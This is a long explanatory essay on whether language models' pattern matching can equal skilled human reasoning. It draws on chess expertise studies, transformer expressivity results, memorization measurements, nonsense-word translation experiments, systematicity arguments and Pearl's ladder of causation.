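# Can pattern matching at scale match skilled human reasoning, and can a large memory make up for weak connections between ideas?

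## What pattern matching, reasoning, memory and correlation mean here

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Companies build them by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on a large share of the text on the internet. The finished model can recall more facts than any person, translate, write software and work through math problems.

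Researchers disagree about how models solve problems. Some think that models match patterns, that people do much the same, and that enough pattern matching will equal skilled human reasoning. Others think human intelligence depends on a different kind of ability. A third view is that models are weak at connecting what they have stored, but that a very large memory can make up for this. People on all sides use "pattern matching", often in different senses, and distinguishing those senses resolves some of the disagreement.

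### How a language model learns and answers

Training begins by teaching the network to predict text. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the network a stretch of them. The network gives every possible next token a probability. A training procedure then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters, so that the network would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

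A network trained to predict the next token can better predict the last line of a worked sum if something inside it can add. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that this training does two unrelated things: it picks up knowledge, and it builds small circuits inside the network for solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge because he suspects that models rely on it too heavily. Critics who call a model "just a next-token predictor" are describing its training task, which doesn't settle how the network predicts well. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls this a confusion of levels and adds that, at the level where the label fits, a person is a predictor of the next sense-impression.

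A further round of training turns a language model into a reasoning model. Developers give it problems with known answers and have it write out intermediate steps before the final answer, which a program then checks. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the plain version of the method, in which a matching answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the expected reward. The steps aren't graded, but ways of working that tend to produce right answers become more common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of training as central to OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and related reasoning models. However, it needs an automatic checker, and *SARL* (2026) describes that need as a bottleneck in fields where the truth is ambiguous.

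Writing the steps down helps because of how the network is built. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed stack of layers to produce one new token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it. A hard question gets the same number of layers as an easy one. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping them in pairs and asks where each has ended up. The obvious method needs the result of each swap before it can handle the next, so a long enough series takes more steps than one pass through the layers allows, however much the network has stored.

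A written token changes this, because it joins the input for the next pass. If *w* is the text so far and *F*(*w*) is the token that the network produces from it, the next pass works on *w* followed by *F*(*w*), and the text keeps growing in the same way. It serves as scratch paper. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what theorists have proved about the gain:

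- With no written steps, and with realistic numerical precision, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems within reach of circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input grows.
- A few steps, growing only with the logarithm of the input's length, leave it inside TC⁰.
- If the number of steps may grow as a polynomial in the input's length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

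*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a more direct version, that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any Boolean circuit of size *T* if it writes *T* steps. In its experiments, written steps greatly improved performance on tasks like cup shuffling, especially for networks with few layers. One caveat to these theorems is that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, although theorists believe it is. The theorems also describe what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may not find that setting.

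### Stored knowledge and working memory

Stored knowledge is whatever a model has absorbed into its weights during training, which is far from a copy of the text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of small models by training them on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model could retain information about them only by memorising it. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would have a capacity of about one five-hundredth of a bit per token.

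So the network can't memorise all of its training text. On real text, the models in the study memorised until they were full, then stored less about particular passages and began to learn general patterns. It can be hard to tell from a model's output whether an answer came from memorised text or general patterns. A model that gives the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have stored the number or calculated it.

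Isolated facts can't be compressed this way. The year a student hacking contest first ran, for example, can't be worked out from anything else, so a model can only know it by having stored it. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) compiled 1,400 such questions, graded by obscurity. Across 93 models of known size, accuracy rose in step with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. In reasoning and instruction-following, by contrast, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, according to an estimate that Li cites. Li concludes that facts and skills are distinct resources competing for the same parameters. That seems right for isolated facts, but it is less clear for connected knowledge, where one piece helps to reconstruct another, because Li deliberately excluded such questions.

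Working memory is what a system can hold and use during one task. For a language model this means the context window, which contains the question, any documents that came with it and everything the model has written so far, together with any notes or saved reasoning that it can reread. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Asked about a book, a model will often give an account that is roughly right; with the chapter pasted into the window, it does much better. Patel put rough numbers on the difference. One large model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token of its training text, against some 320 kilobytes of temporary storage for each token in its window. (Both figures count storage space, and much of that space may hold little of use.)

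Psychologists also distinguish holding information from working on it. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave language models standard tests designed for people. Six open models repeated 50 digits with almost no mistakes, while people can repeat about seven. The same models scored between 0 and 83 percent when asked to reverse 15 digits, a task on which people typically manage only five. But people did much better on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning and the player has to work out the new one from feedback. Healthy adults get about 77 percent right, and no model got much above half. The models were small and already dated, so their scores are a poor guide to the best current systems, but they do show that a system can have a large working memory and poor control over what is in it.

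### Three senses of "pattern matching"

In the broadest sense, pattern matching means responding to an input based on its similarity to regularities already learned. What the term covers depends on what counts as similar.

**Surface matching** means producing a familiar answer because the input shares wording with a familiar question. People who use "pattern matching" dismissively usually mean this. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in a strategy journal, gives a similar account of language models, describing them as devices that recombine patterns of text, with a bias toward whatever was frequent in training.

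**Structural matching** relies on how the parts are arranged, regardless of which words fill them. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the content words in ordinary passages with nonsense, kept the word order, grammatical endings and small words such as "in" and "the", and asked models to translate the result. In one unpublished text, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair"; the original had "a second chair". In a sports report tested on the day it appeared, a model correctly turned 88 "plonges" for 884 "spelchs" into 88 receptions for 884 yards, though it named the wrong teams. Shared vocabulary can't explain much of this, because few of the original content words remained.

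**Chained matching** runs many matches in sequence, each on the result of the one before. The machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux points out that someone who has memorised every sum of two numbers below ten must either master the logic of addition or memorise more sums to add larger numbers. The schoolbook method combines the memorised sums with a rule for carrying, and repeats these steps to add numbers of any length.

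Chains of reasoning are fragile, however. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and errors go uncorrected, a chain of a hundred steps is right about 37 percent of the time, and a chain of a thousand about once in 23,000 attempts. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought it a miracle that the human mind can string a thousand arguments together without contradicting itself. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, who quote him, say that minds often do contradict themselves, and they credit much of our success to aids such as notation, diagrams and language.

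The Monty Hall problem, a familiar riddle, illustrates all three. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. In a variant, the host doesn't know where the car is, trips, and knocks open one of the other two doors at random, which happens to reveal a goat. Should the contestant still switch?

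Surface matching on the doors, the goat and the offer gives the famous answer, to switch, which is now wrong. Structural matching can give the right answer if it takes account of the host's ignorance and matches the case to a raffle in which somebody else's ticket has just lost, which improves the odds of all the remaining tickets equally. Chained matching reaches the answer by counting cases. The car can be behind any of three doors and the host can hit either of two, which makes six equally likely cases. Two of them drop out because the fall would have revealed the car. Of the remaining four, two favour staying and two favour switching, so switching gains nothing.

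Each step in that count is a routine move that anyone who has studied probability has seen many times, but the conclusion need not be stored anywhere. If reasoning means combining several pieces of information in steps to reach a conclusion that was not directly stored, then chained matching counts as reasoning. "It is only pattern matching" is therefore an objection only if the speaker specifies which sense they mean.

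A right answer doesn't show which process produced it, either. This version of the riddle has been in print for years, so any model that had absorbed the discussion could solve it by surface matching. Collins and Thorne (2026) report in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that ChatGPT failed another altered Monty Hall problem in 2023 and that models were solving it about a year later. They attribute the change to new text about the puzzle or corrections by hand, not to better reasoning. They may be right, but success on a puzzle that had become well known fits both explanations.

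### What "correlation" means in this debate

Statisticians use "correlation" for a number that measures how closely two quantities move together. In the argument about memory, it means the ability to notice that separately stored pieces of knowledge bear on one another. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) reproduces the challenge that made the issue prominent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made a single new connection leading to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that a cure follows. His premise concerned the models of early 2025, but the ability he described is worth looking for in any model.

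Correlation differs from recall, because a model may give each of two related facts correctly when asked and still never connect them. It also differs from drawing a conclusion once both facts are in the context window, which is ordinary reasoning over working memory. The hard part is bringing the second fact to bear when both are in the weights and the question doesn't mention it. A larger memory holds more pairs worth noticing, but a million facts make about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless, so checking them one by one is a poor substitute for a sense of what is relevant.

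### Three questions in one

Whether pattern matching can match skilled human reasoning is really three questions, and people often answer one with evidence about another.

Matching skilled human reasoning can mean producing work good enough to replace a skilled person's, or getting there by the same kind of thinking. Collins and Thorne separate these questions of output and process, since on their account a machine can reach human-like success by other than human-like means. For example, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe human arithmetic as slow and driven by patterns, whereas a pocket calculator follows the same procedure whatever numbers it adds, yet calculators have replaced people for long division. So whether a model thinks like a skilled person doesn't settle whether its work is as good. Even a first-year student who thinks in the same way as a professor may get the proof wrong. Process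 is still a clue to how a system will do on problems that nobody has tried it on yet.

The remaining question is how much data, computing and checking the output requires. Language models learn from vastly more text than a person ever encounters. They can also use computing wastefully. The reasoning models that de Langis and colleagues tested often wrote thousands of tokens to identify the middle letter in a short row, which takes people less than about half a second. Written reasoning did improve the results, raising one small model's score from 47 to 91 percent on the harder rows. Checking is the easiest requirement to overlook. A program can test code or compare a sum with its known answer in moments, but an expert may need to go through a legal opinion or a diagnosis line by line. The model saves the expert no time if checking takes as long as writing would have.

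## The case that reasoning is pattern matching

If a chain of matches can count as reasoning, perhaps all reasoning is pattern matching. The strongest form of this view holds that skilled thinking is recognition at many levels of abstraction, from a single word or chess piece to the structure of a whole argument. An expert knows more patterns than a novice, including more abstract ones, and finds the relevant one faster. On this view, anything that makes a brain or a computer better at matching patterns should also make it better at reasoning.

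Psychologists held versions of the view that reasoning is pattern matching long before language models existed. Much of their evidence comes from chess, which is a hard case for the view because it seems to test pure calculation.

### What chess masters see

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players of different strengths choose moves. He found no large differences in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. But masters thought of good moves almost at once, while weaker players spent much of their time analyzing bad ones. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, repeats de Groot's remark that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

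De Groot also showed players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 of roughly 25 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. Some of these positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, which the master found confusing, and he got 81 percent right on a calmer set. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

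Chase and Simon explained the master's advantage by proposing that everyone can hold only a few items in mind at once, but that a master's items are larger. Each is a "chunk", a familiar group of pieces such as a castled king behind its pawns. They timed the players as they put the pieces down and treated any pause of more than two seconds as a boundary between chunks. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Memory for whole games seems to have played little part. The master recognised four of the nine calmer positions, but recalled them hardly better than the five he didn't know (83 percent against 79).

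Some chunks also bring to mind the moves that tend to work in that kind of position, which extends the theory from memory to thinking. This would explain why masters find good moves so quickly.

The study tested only three players, and the master recalled more chunks as well as larger ones, which the theory had not predicted. Still, the broad finding has held up. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* notes that experts in many other fields are also better at recalling meaningful material from their own field. The finding about random boards needs a correction, because Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled the available studies and found that experts keep a moderate advantage even on random material. They argue that this supports chunking, since a few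 small chunks will turn up by chance on any shuffled board.

The usual estimate is that a chess master has stored about 50,000 chunks. Gobet and Simon, in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, support that figure by comparing a computer simulation with human players, although Dennis Holding thought it too high. Gobet and Simon also found that players recall a position less well when it is mirrored, which suggests that a chunk is a particular set of pieces on particular squares. If masters stored the general idea of a castled king, mirroring should hardly matter. Their skill is specialised in other ways too. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes research by Bilalić and colleagues on players who specialise in certain openings. On positions from openings they didn't play, their performance fell by about one standard deviation of skill, enough to reduce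 a grandmaster to the level of a master.

### Masters also search

Holding argued that chess skill depends on searching ahead, general knowledge and evaluating positions, and he denied that pattern recognition was important. One way to test this is to give players less time. Recognition takes seconds, so if skill depends mostly on recognition, playing faster should weaken masters' play only a little.

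Chabris and Hearst compared top grandmasters' slow games, at about three minutes a move, with their rapid games, at under 30 seconds. Blunders rose from 5.02 to 6.85 per thousand moves. They called this a substantial loss and took it as evidence for search. Gobet concluded the opposite from the same numbers, because cutting thinking time by a factor of six had raised blunders by only 36.5 percent. It is hard to say who is right, because neither side had predicted how large the loss should be. Counting blunders also misses small errors, which Gobet accepts may decide more games at the top level.

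Gobet's other example is Garry Kasparov, who played national teams of four to eight opponents simultaneously and still performed well within grandmaster strength. His median performance was 2682 on the Elo scale, which runs from about 500 for weak players to about 3000 for the strongest humans. (A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, or about 91 percent with a 400-point lead.)

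Gobet's better argument is that recognition works inside search. When a master imagines a move, the resulting position contains chunks that suggest the next move to consider. His computer model of this process, given 150,000 chunks to approximate a grandmaster, gets 23 percent of its candidate moves from chunks, 62 percent from larger patterns that grow out of them, and only 15 percent from general rules of thumb. On this account, a master's calculation would be a chain of pattern matches. This convincingly explains where candidate moves come from, but the player still has to keep track of the imagined positions and compare how they turn out.

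Attempts to predict people's chess moves also suggest that recognition matters a great deal. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict the next move of a player with a given rating. Without search, it picked the actual move 57.1 percent of the time. For an earlier and larger model, adding search raised accuracy only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent. But these were fast online games, in which people have little time to calculate.

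### A chess network that plays without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how well transformers could play chess by recognition alone. They took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move, and a simple program chooses the one with the highest rating without trying out any sequence of moves.

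The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, almost exactly as many as DeepMind's earlier system, AlphaZero, solved with search. Stored answers can't explain these results, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, and virtually every new game soon reaches positions that weren't.

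The network also had weaknesses. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps because they exploit tactical mistakes more effectively, though the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. It received only the current position, so it couldn't detect an approaching draw by repetition. When it was winning easily, it sometimes switched between several winning plans without completing any, because it rated them all as near-certain wins. The team had Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so an engine that searches contributed to the 2895 rating.

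Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the label overstates the evidence, because online ratings tend to be high and nobody has tested such networks in slow games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) adds that the DeepMind network falls closer to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. That looks like a bigger drop than a human grandmaster suffers in an unfamiliar opening, although the two drops are measured differently.

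Search also helps programs that already recognise patterns well. In the DeepMind team's tournament, the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero's best rating without search was 2418, compared with 2858 with search. By the Elo formula, the version with search should take about 93 percent of the points against the version without it.

The network also learned from data labelled by Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through possible moves. The labelling would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years. Chase and Simon thought that people learn in a similar way, with slow, conscious deductions turning into fast perception after years of practice. In both cases recognition stores the results of earlier reasoning, which doesn't explain where the first solutions come from. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine that labelled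 its data.

"Without search" describes the program around a network, and the network may still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the part of Leela that proposes moves. A small separate model, trained to read that part's internal activity, could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy in positions with a single best line. Altering the activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move Leela chose. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, along more than one line of play. So training on patterns can produce something like calculation. Supporters of the view that reasoning is pattern matching can count that as a success, but it also means we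 can't tell from the strength of these networks what recognition achieves without calculation.

A network's output also does not always reflect what it has computed. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead. In some puzzles, the network's middle layers find the winning move, but the final layer replaces it with a safer one. When the network that Miłosz and colleagues studied failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71 percent of the time. They also trained a copy on puzzles alone. It improved more than any other version at spotting the patterns in puzzles, but lost about 260 Elo points in actual play.

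### Associations built on associations

Chess has fixed rules and a small board. To extend the argument to thinking in general, its supporters need to explain how recognition could produce an inference.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist who helped found modern neural-network research, described thinking as a network settling into the state that best satisfies many constraints at once. Reading "yuo cna raed tihs" works this way. Each scrambled word is ambiguous alone but limits what its neighbours could be, and only one reading of the whole sentence makes sense. The social scientist Howard Margolis applied a similar idea to judgment. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) quotes his view that cognition is "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues", in which each response becomes part of the cue for the next.

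Trenton Bricken, then a researcher at Anthropic with a background in neuroscience, put the case in terms of transformers. He told Patel in 2024 that "most intelligence is pattern matching" and that a hierarchy of associative memories can do a great deal of it (*Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*). An associative memory stores pairs of keys and values. Given a query, it returns a blend of the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys are most like the query. Attention in a transformer does the same. If the query is *q* and the stored pairs are (*k*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ), the output is the sum of the values *v*ᵢ, each weighted in proportion to exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ).

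Such a memory can clean up a poor cue, as when someone recognises a friend's face through rain. It can also return something different from the cue, which then serves as the next query. Bricken's example is the alphabet, where A brings up B and B brings up C. In a transformer, each layer's queries already contain what earlier layers retrieved, so later lookups can be more abstract. In another of his examples, a wedding ring starts as an object and comes to stand for many associations in later layers.

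Patel objected that Sherlock Holmes gets from a tattoo to a culprit by deduction. He asked whether that was just higher-level association, and Bricken thought it was. In Bricken's account, Holmes would hold many clues in a large working memory, query them repeatedly as his theory developed, and use each result to decide what to look up next.

This explains how lookups could add up to an inference. It is less clear how the system learns which of its many associations to follow, and Bricken admitted that he had no crisp account of where storing information ends and reasoning begins. If "association" is also stretched to cover every deduction, no observation could show that reasoning is anything else. Supporters of the pattern-matching view do make a testable prediction, which is that a system that responds to the whole of a situation should be swayed by details irrelevant to the answer.

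### Recovering meaning from nonsense

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas draw on the linguist Adele Goldberg, who argued that a language is a large collection of patterns, ranging from specific to general. "Kick the bucket" is a fixed phrase. "To jog ___ memory" has a slot that accepts "her" but not "envelope's". The more general pattern subject-verb-object-object fits both "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "He baked her a muffin". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas use nonsense-word translations to test how much meaning a model can recover when few of the specific patterns remain.

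One of the researchers' examples began as a Reddit post by someone who had bought *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch bacon, and tasted it before wondering whether it was safe to eat raw. In the nonsense version, the writer wonders "if psive is veich sprebb in the Splud". OpenAI's o3 turned this into a question about whether the flavouring MSG is safe to eat in the United States. It got the food and the country wrong but recovered the story, in which a couple buy something in a grocery, taste it at home, read the label afterwards and find conflicting advice. When the researchers replaced "Splud" with "Netherlands", that one real word led the model to use its knowledge of Dutch food, and it wrote about a Dutch smoked beef that sat next to the ham and salami.

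The post was only days old, so, as with the sports report, it couldn't have been in the model's training data. Another of their demonstrations is weaker evidence. They replaced every content word in a passage about American law with "BLANK", and Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the main point, that federal law overrides state law. But it also correctly named Massachusetts, which nothing in the blanked passage indicated. The passage had appeared in the supplement to a published paper, so the model may have drawn on a memory of it, or on knowledge of similar disputes.

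In the sports report, the model rendered "seven years of relative mediocrity" as "earlier seasons of steady growth", which is nearly the opposite. The grammar is the same whether a player was mediocre or improving, so a model working from structure has little basis for choosing between them. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas give only a few examples and say that fuller results will follow.

### How content affects people and models

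Irrelevant content affects how people reason. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choices are the vowel and the odd number, but most people choose the vowel and the even number. When the rule has the same logic but is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, far more people correctly check the beer drinker and the person who is under age. People can also misapply simple definitions. Nearly all the adults that Lupyan tested could say what makes a number even, but they often took 798 for odd, and many of those who got it right still called it "less even" than 400.

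Studdiford and Lupyan tested whether models are swayed in the same way. They gave 142 online participants and 46 language models short everyday scenes with a missing word and two possible answers. Some scenes asked for the outcome of an event and others for its cause. Each person saw 55 of the 433 items. People averaged 71 percent correct, where guessing would give 50.

In one item, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Turning around doesn't move Chicago, so it is still north. People got 64 percent of such items right when they involved distant places, and 58 percent when they involved nearby things such as a painting. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a city makes people think of a map, where directions are fixed, while a painting makes them think of a room. But the gap is small, and another result doesn't fit this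 explanation. If a painting makes people think of a room, they should do better on questions about left, right, front and behind when the things are nearby. They scored 67 percent on these questions for nearby things and 75 percent for distant ones, although the items also differed in other ways.

Other differences were much larger. In one question, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and people had to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. About 79 percent correctly said colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1 percent did. It may be harsh to call this a reasoning error, because people heat stew on stoves, and a reader may reasonably assume that the question mentions the stove because Ali is about to do so. That is still a response to familiar content, as the theory predicts, but the content isn't entirely irrelevant.

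People's mistakes weren't just lapses of attention. Studdiford and Lupyan gave the test to a second group (70 people according to their results, 49 according to their methods) and later repeated questions that members of the group had got wrong. Scores the two times correlated at 0.60, and a mistake the first time made a mistake the second time 3.84 times as likely. Calculating that last figure requires also repeating questions that people had first got right, but Studdiford and Lupyan don't mention doing this in their methods. Participants also justified their answers in writing, including the wrong ones.

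The same kinds of question were hard for models and people. The closest match was a small Google model, gemma-4-12b, whose results correlated with people's at 0.89 across the categories of question, though it was right only 61 percent of the time. The similarity remained after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were, so simple word associations don't account for it.

They then looked for the cause inside the models. They studied attention heads, the separate attention mechanisms that run side by side in each layer, though they often write of "neurons". For each item they wrote three variants that changed the answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and three that didn't, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain". They ran the original item with one head's activity replaced by its activity from a variant, and measured how much the model's preference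 for the right answer changed. They classed heads that responded mostly to changes like "south" as abstract, and heads that responded mostly to changes like "mountain" as content-sensitive.

Studdiford and Lupyan next switched off heads of each kind. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads made gemma-4-12b's responses much less human-like. Removing abstract heads did less damage than removing heads at random. The result held across 15 models, and they conclude that models respond in human-like ways because of pattern matching.

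The position of the heads could also explain the result. The content-sensitive heads tend to sit in earlier layers, where damage affects everything that comes after. The random heads came from anywhere else in the network, so they don't control for this. Removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more, which could mean either that they do useful work or that the model could no longer process the question properly. Removing random heads from the same layers would help distinguish these explanations.

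No one switched off anything in a person, so applying the result to people relies on people and models making similar mistakes. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human habits through a different mechanism from the one that produces them in people.

### From everyday errors to expert reasoning

The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90 percent) and GPT-5.2 (87 percent), scored well above people but resembled them less. Critics of the idea that better matching makes a better reasoner could say that these models improved by moving away from human-style matching. But some loss of resemblance is unavoidable, because a model that makes few mistakes can share few of people's mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote longer reasoning on the items that people found harder, so it still resembled them in that respect.

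Studdiford and Lupyan didn't examine how these two models work internally, but they guess that further training taught the models to form abstractions better suited to the task, without giving up pattern matching. That is possible, but it weakens the simple version of the argument. To answer the stew question correctly, a system has to match on where the stew is and ignore the strong link between stew and stoves, which leads to the wrong answer. Reasoning well therefore depends on which patterns a system responds to, as well as how many it knows.

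Studdiford and Lupyan give a reasonable explanation for why people would think in such an unreliable way. Abstract rules work well when a problem is clearly defined, but most everyday problems aren't, and rules often leave out the details that matter. The researchers know of no evidence that training in logic or arithmetic improves everyday reasoning of the kind they tested.

These findings are better evidence about ordinary thinking than about skilled thinking. The participants were online workers choosing quickly between two answers, and Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the same people can reconsider and see their mistake. Noticing that a first answer is wrong is a large part of what experts do. This checking may be one more learned pattern, triggered by a cue such as a surprising result, as a supporter of the view could argue, but neither of Lupyan's papers tested experts working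 in their own fields with the time and tools to check their answers.

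## The case that human intelligence needs something more

If noticing a mistake is just another learned pattern, a system that learned enough patterns would have every ability a skilled thinker has. Critics of this idea usually point to one of four abilities that they consider different in kind from pattern matching: combining symbols systematically, reasoning about causes, learning new skills from little experience, and inventing explanations. Some of their arguments concern what a system can produce, while others concern how it works internally or how much experience it needs to learn.

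### Combining ideas systematically

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), ask the reader to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. Someone could learn from it how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. Anyone who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, called this property systematicity: whoever can handle one combination of ideas can handle its structural variants too. Their argument runs as follows:

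1. Thought is systematic as well as speech. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John. Animals are probably the same. It would be odd to find one that could learn to pick the picture with a square larger than a triangle but could never learn the reverse.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that the mind has operations that respond to the arrangement.
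3. The neural networks of the 1980s had no such parts. A network might have one feature for John as the lover and another for John as the loved one, with no more connection between them than either has to "has a handle". What it inferred depended on which things had occurred together in training.
4. So the mind, at the level where we describe thoughts, is not a network of that kind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain's neurons might form a network that runs a symbol system, much as a chip runs a program. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this creates for people who favour neural networks. Either their networks can't explain systematicity, and so don't provide an adequate theory of the mind, or they explain it by running a symbol system, and so don't provide an alternative to one.

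Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument implies that a pure pattern matcher should sometimes handle one arrangement of ideas but fail on the reverse arrangement, if its training covered only one of them. But the argument is about mechanism, so if a neural network never showed such gaps, they could say that it had come to implement a symbol system. It is therefore a mistake to cite them, as people often do, as predicting that neural networks will never reason well.

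Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had already built networks with structured representations. Those researchers designed the structure in, whereas a language model has to learn it. But its training text comes from systematic speakers, so it predicts better if it becomes systematic too. The nonsense translations suggest that models do learn some of this structure, since memorized phrases wouldn't help them translate "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that a small transformer, after practising on a long series of made-up tasks, combined newly taught words about as systematically as people did. It still failed at kinds of generalization it hadn't practised, so it seems fair to call it partly systematic.

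Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that no neural network could have an expandable memory. People can follow harder sentences if they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by working memory and not by their grasp of grammar. A conventional computer is similar, because extra storage lets the same program handle larger problems. In the networks of the 1980s, the weights were the only lasting memory, and adding memory meant adding units, which changed how the network computed. The argument no longer holds, because a transformer's context window keeps text outside the weights, and a model can use its own written steps as scratch paper without any change to the network.

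They also used the limits of memory and attention to excuse human lapses. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but they thought this didn't show that people lack the rule for such sentences. That is reasonable, and the same explanation could cover people's trouble with Wason's cards. But a critic who excuses people this way should check whether a model's lapses have a similar cause before counting them against it.

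### Reasoning about causes

Suppose half the people in a town take a vitamin, and 80 percent of them are well, compared with 40 percent of the rest. If the vitamin causes the whole difference, giving it to everyone would leave 80 percent of the town well. But if the vitamin does nothing and healthy people are just more likely to take it, giving it to everyone would leave 60 percent well, the same as now. The observed figures are identical in both cases, so collecting more of the same data can't show which is true.

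The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this. P(well | vitamin) is the probability that someone who happens to take the vitamin is well, and P(well | do(vitamin)) is the probability that someone would be well if we made them take it. In the example, P(well | vitamin) is 0.8 whatever the vitamin's effect, but P(well | do(vitamin)) could be 0.8 or 0.6.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. *The Ladder of Causation* gives an example of each. On the bottom rung, association, someone asks what they can infer about a disease from a symptom. On the middle rung, intervention, they ask whether studying more would improve their test score. On the top rung, counterfactuals, they ask whether they would be healthier today if they had quit smoking a year ago. *The seven tools of causal inference with reflections on machine learning* (2018)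 summarises Pearl's rule that answering a question requires information from the same rung or a higher one.

Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose half the patients given a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or half of all patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it. The results fit both explanations, so they can't show whether Ann, who took the drug and recovered, would have recovered without it. She would have if the drug does nothing, but not if there are two kinds of patient.

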